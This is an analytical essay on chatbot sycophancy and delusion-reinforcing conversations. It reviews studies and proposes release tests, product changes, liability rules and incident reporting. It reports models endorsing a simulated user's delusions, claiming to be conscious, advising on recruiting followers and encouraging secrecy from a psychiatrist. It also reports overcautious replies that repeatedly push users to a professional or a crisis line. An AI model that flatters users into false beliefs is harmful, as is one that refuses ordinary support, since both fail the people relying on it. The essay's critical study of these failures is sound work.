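Retraining alone does not explain the errors reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025 preprint). When the researchers trained models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They ran this check on two models in the preprint and added GPT-4o in the published version.

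The result for sadness is a good argument for universal safeguards. Nobody designed these models to treat sad people worse, and a developer who fixed the problem for everyone would help sad users most without having to identify them.

The easiest correction is to add a line to the system prompt, which was also OpenAI's first response in April. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested an instruction to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises. The test used eight versions of Google's Gemini and 350 messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Average sycophancy fell from 2.21 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, and from 3.27 to 1.28 for messages that demanded praise of the user's intellect. A more elaborate instruction, which made the model reason through several steps first, did worse in seven of the eight versions.

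These results are encouraging but preliminary. A Gemini model did the scoring, and Keough, three members of his family and one other person checked a sample of its scores. All of the messages invited the model to go along with something it shouldn't, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the instruction would lead a chatbot to contradict users who are right. Developers should measure that before they add such an instruction for all users.

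### Testing with long conversations

Many safety tests grade a model's reply to a single message, which can still reveal a lot. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT with 79 messages that suggested psychosis and 79 similar messages that did not. Clinicians then rated how appropriate each reply was.

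*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that, for the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for the others. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) puts the figure at 26. The gap between the two figures matters less than it seems to, because odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events. If 5% of ordinary messages drew a less than fully appropriate reply, a ratio of 26 would mean that 58% of psychotic messages did, and a ratio of 43 would mean 69%. For GPT-5, then the default for paying customers, the ratio was about nine.

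According to JAMA Network's release of the same title, people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor, and so more likely to use the free version. Protections for every user would have to cover the free version as well as paid subscriptions.

Single messages can't show what happens after weeks of conversation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, used a long transcript to test this. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe he is living in a simulation, and talked to GPT-5 for 116 turns in September 2025. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious.

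The researchers then gave five models either none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a new message from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model replied as though the earlier conversation had been its own. Raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behavior, such as offering another explanation or suggesting outside help.

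| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of more delusional history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Slightly less risky and safer |

GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history and 2.12 with the full history, so a test of only first messages would have made it look fairly cautious. This was the original release, a year older than the update that OpenAI withdrew. Raters found its praise mild and its warmth the lowest of the five models. Its main fault was accepting whatever Lee told it, which a chatbot could still do if its developer removed every compliment.

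One fictional man and one reply per message are a narrow basis for ranking models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 users who had reported harm, and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. The original replies showed behaviours that the researchers class as delusional, such as endorsing a delusion, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. That comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it showed these behaviours only 50.3% of the time. The fairer estimate is therefore a drop from about 50% to 16%, which is still large.

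Progress has not been steady, though. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in only 63.2% of the relevant cases, though the original replies did so in 25.0%. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably better. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are better evidence of what developers can achieve than of how the latest chatbots behave.

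The two tests give different results for long conversations. More history made GPT-5.2 safer in the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, but in *DelusionEval* it made GPT-5.4 somewhat more likely to show delusional behaviour and less likely to discourage violence. This may be because Lee's story escalates plainly throughout, which makes the danger easier to recognize than in a real person's messages. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to each test conversation, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Developers can't assume that a model that passes a test with 20 messages will also pass one with 400.

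Long tests are expensive, and the developer would pay for them. They also need real conversations, which are hard to make anonymous. Moore and colleagues kept their public test to about 20 messages per conversation partly for that reason. Automatic grading is cheaper than human grading but less reliable. The method they used agreed with human raters about 78% of the time.

Three further choices would make a release test more useful. The first is to grade how far a reply goes to please the user. Keough found that whether a model refused or complied accounted for only 29% of the variation in sycophancy, since many sycophantic replies answer messages that ask for nothing harmful. The second is to test the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost always test models through the interface for programmers, which can behave differently from the app. The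 third is to report separate scores for susceptible users, because Williams and Carroll found that a model can behave badly with them and well with everyone else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this by adding a sentence about feeling sad to each question, which takes almost no extra work.

### Changes to the product

Break reminders are the best-known design measure that applies to every user. They are meant to give users a chance to sleep, eat or talk to somebody, and they cost companies very little. No trial covered here tests whether they shorten sessions or prevent delusions. A user will probably dismiss a reminder if the chatbot has just told him that the world's banks depend on him. A compulsory pause would be harder to ignore, but it would also lock out a nurse using the chatbot on a night shift.

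Reminders could also go to the chatbot. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compare chatbots that get repeated prompts meant to bring them back to reality with chatbots that get a single instruction at the start or no instruction. Their pilot has only 27 conversations, all with simulated users, so it can do little more than show whether a larger trial is worthwhile.

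A limit on claims of sentience would address a belief that appears in many of the reported cases. GPT-4o wrote to Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when it had no conversation history, but wrote "I am an emergent mind" after the full transcript. Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote at first that it had no feelings, then professed love once the researchers called it Anima and mentioned discoveries they had made together. The limit would therefore have to hold late in a conversation as well as at the start.

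Fiction makes such a limit hard to write. Novelists and people who enjoy role-play would want an exemption, which seems reasonable. But Nicholls and colleagues think Grok failed largely because it treated delusional messages as invitations to co-write a story. When Lee claimed to be an administrator of the simulation, Grok confirmed it and advised him on recruiting followers. An exemption for fiction would have to apply only when the user had clearly asked for it, and a chatbot might still need to check from time to time that the user knew it was a story. These checks would spoil the mood for some people, though less than a ban would.

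Memory settings are another option. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at once, so it soon lost the beginning of a long conversation. Some models can now take in hundreds of times as much, and several also store personal details between conversations. A reset removes the chatbot's earlier messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that these messages did the most to sustain delusions in the logs it analyzed.

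But whether a reset helps depends on the model. It would have helped a user of GPT-4o, which was much safer with no history. It would have done little for a user of Grok, whose risk score was 1.65 in reply to a first message. With Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, a reset could have made things worse, because their replies became safer when the conversation included more of Lee's story. Limiting chatbot memory for everyone would also take away a feature that many people value. A limit makes more sense as a temporary measure for a model that fails long tests, or as a setting that users can choose.

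Brooks's recovery suggests a way to apply the same idea with less computation. He abandoned his theory after a chatbot that hadn't seen the earlier conversation assessed a neutral description of the theory. When a conversation produced an extraordinary claim, a company's software could send a short neutral summary to a copy of the model without the history, then show the user the answer. This would take only one extra reply. But no study described here has tested this, and much would depend on the summary. If the chatbot in the original conversation wrote it, the summary could be as slanted as the leading question that Gemini first answered by flattering Brooks.

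Chatbots can also suggest that a user consult another person, and at the very least they should not discourage it. After 50 turns, GPT-4o supported Lee's plan to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist and told him that keeping them in the chat "creates a sanctuary". A rule against encouraging this kind of secrecy would hardly inconvenience ordinary users, as long as a chatbot could still help someone keep a secret from, say, a violent partner.

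### Warnings and whether people notice

Warnings are popular with lawmakers because they don't require changes to the product. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a user who understood exactly how a sycophantic bot chose its messages was much safer. Real users know much less, and in experiments they tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

Some users notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users had learned to distrust openings such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". They tested the chatbot with business ideas they knew to be bad, asked the same question in different ways, or compared its answer with another chatbot's. At least one pretended to be someone else, similar to what Brooks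 did with Gemini. These techniques are sensible to teach. But the researchers searched for discussions of sycophancy, so the posts don't show how many users never notice it.

Most of these tests also require the user to be somewhat suspicious. A startup founder can propose a bad idea on purpose, but someone who believes he has made a great discovery has little reason to do that.

Software could try to detect and label sycophantic replies for users. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again after stating a preference opposite to the model's first answer. Between 5% and 56% of the new answers reversed the original judgment, depending on the model. The best detector that used only the answer averaged about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

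That accuracy is too low for a label. Suppose a chatbot reverses itself in 10% of replies, and a detector is right 65% of the time about both kinds of reply. Only 17% of its warnings would be correct, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Real replies may be easier to judge, because the researchers told the models not to open with giveaways such as praise for the user's choice. A company can also ask its own model the same question without the user's opinion and compare the two answers, which is information the researchers' detector didn't have.

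### A legal duty to every user

Product liability law already protects people who belong to no special group. Under one common American test, set out in the American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. An adult with no psychiatric history could rely on this test as easily as anyone else. A liable company generally has to pay for the whole injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile.

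As more people read about flattering chatbots, the ordinary consumer comes to expect flattery, so under this test a company can argue that the danger was as obvious as that of a sharp knife. Warnings would strengthen this defence. Many courts also use, or prefer, a second test, based on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Research on chatbots is more useful for this second test. Nicholls and colleagues argue that the safer models in their study set a baseline that other developers should now have to meet, and a plaintiff could use the same comparison to show that a safer design was available.

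Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let claims against Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Sycophancy could count as either, because training produces it but it reaches the user as words. A plaintiff must also prove that the chatbot caused the illness, which is difficult for the same reasons that the case reports are hard to interpret.

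A statute could avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to take reasonable care to protect every user from sycophancy and delusion, and to prove that they had run specified tests. Companies would pay for this at first, but users would eventually face higher prices or more cautious chatbots. Chatbots could become much more cautious if companies feared lawsuits over chatbots that harmfully agreed with users but not over ones that were cold and unhelpful.

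### Incident reports

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can send reports too. A chatbot regulator could collect similar reports that include the model's version, the hours of use and, if the user agreed, the conversation.

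Reports can't establish how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Drug regulators therefore look for reactions that appear unusually often for one product. Let $a$ be the reports about one model that mention delusions and $b$ its other reports, and let $c$ and $d$ be the same counts for all other models. A standard measure is

$$\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}.$$

If 30 of 200 reports about one model mentioned delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about other models, the ratio of the two rates (15% and 5%) would be 3. That would justify an investigation but not a conclusion, because a single news story about one model can produce a burst of reports.

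A register of incidents with dates and chatbot versions would have let researchers compare, at least roughly, patients from before and after OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update. Clinics would have to start asking patients about chatbots, which takes staff time. Patients would give up some privacy, and companies would probably object to a public list of incidents they might not have caused.

### Coldness, false alarms and lost comfort

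Critics of universal safeguards worry that a chatbot built for the most fragile user will be cold to everyone. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless user who gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the messages as signs of illness on day 3. It advised the user to stop talking to it and see a professional on 28 of the 30 days, and it offered almost no emotional support once it was consistently treating the user as ill.

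The alarm was justified in this script, because the user did get worse. But many people who are tired, stressed and having odd experiences soon feel better, and a chatbot that told all of them to see a professional would drive some away. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports one Reddit user's complaint that ChatGPT repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line during an argument in which it was wrong about the facts.

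Other models had the opposite problem. Over 30 days, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others never treated the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant was clearly treating them that way by day 21 and was very supportive, but it never advised the user to take a break from talking to it.

Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to combining the two, offering nearly as much support as GPT-5.1 Instant and advising stepping away on 23 days. This comparison is rough because the raters agreed poorly about emotional support and each model had only one conversation. But the same model also did well with Lee, and Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models often used their relationship with him to help change his mind, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed that a warm style tends to bring more errors, but warmth doesn't seem to make safe behaviour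 impossible.

The loss of comfort is harder to dismiss. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirmation from ChatGPT, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some users lost something they relied on, with little time to adjust. OpenAI brought it back after users protested, then retired it for good in 2026.

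Measured benefits are smaller than these reactions suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot did no more for people's emotional health than a month with a cold one. But those participants had not chosen their chatbots, and a lonely person who has talked to one for a year might lose more when it is retired. That risk is a reason for companies to give users notice and a period of overlap with the replacement model, but a weaker reason to keep a model that endorses delusions.

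Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred sycophantic chatbots even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A company that reduces flattery when its competitors don't may lose users to them, which is an argument for a common legal minimum.

### A minimum for everyone and more help as risk rises

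The British epidemiologist Michael Marmot used the term "proportionate universalism" in *Fair Society, Healthy Lives*, his 2010 review of health inequalities in England, to mean helping everyone but giving more help to those at a greater disadvantage. Health in England worsened gradually from the richest to the poorest, so helping only the very poorest would have missed most of the problem. Marmot was writing about social disadvantage, but the principle also suits a risk that rises gradually with no natural cut-off.

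For chatbots, it could look like this:

| Who is covered | Measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every user | Training and instructions against unwarranted agreement, release tests with long conversations, no encouragement to hide beliefs from doctors | Developers' money, and less flattery |
| Users who choose it | Memory off, time limits, a plainer tone | Convenience, for those users only |
| Users whose messages show possible signs of trouble | A more careful model, questions about sleep, a neutral second opinion | Slower or blunter replies, often for people who are well |
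| Users with strong signs, after human review | A pause, or a message to a contact the user has named | Privacy, and serious harm if the reviewers are wrong |

The settings in the second row would let people with a known risk protect themselves without telling a company their diagnosis. A psychiatrist could go through the settings with a patient, much as the 19-year-old who relied on "Noah" agreed on limits with his doctors.

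Some early evidence supports the third row. In *AI Psychosis*, researchers had GPT-5 adjust its replies to a running score of how delusional the user's messages sounded, and this made the score rise less. The replies were gentle. When a user described a recurring image of another life, GPT-5 answered that repetition "can make an idea feel more certain than it really is". A reply like that does little harm if the user doesn't need it, which matters when most alarms are false.

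In the earlier invented example, flagged users account for 40 of the 138 cases of delusion, so a targeted safeguard that halves their risk prevents 20. A minimum standard that cuts everyone's risk by 30% prevents 41. Using both prevents about 55, if their effects multiply. The 30% is a guess, but any cut above about 15% would prevent more cases than the targeted safeguard.

Even with the full scheme, most of the cases in this example would still occur. The scheme would also do little to stop a chatbot from misleading people by selecting true facts, because each statement would pass an accuracy check.

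The minimum would also cover only products from companies that adopt it. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT and Gemini models reversed their judgments to suit the user in 11 to 12% of answers, while models from three families that anyone can download did so in 30 to 40%. Many of the downloadable models were small and old, so the gap may have narrowed. But a user who wants the flattery back could still run such a model at home, where no company or regulator would see the conversation.

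The largest gap is in evidence about how chatbots affect people. Every score in these tests measures what a chatbot writes, often to a simulated user or in a conversation that ended months ago. A model that endorses delusions a third as often as its predecessor should help, but the number of people who become ill might fall by much less than two-thirds, because some would have become ill anyway and others might need only a few agreeable replies.
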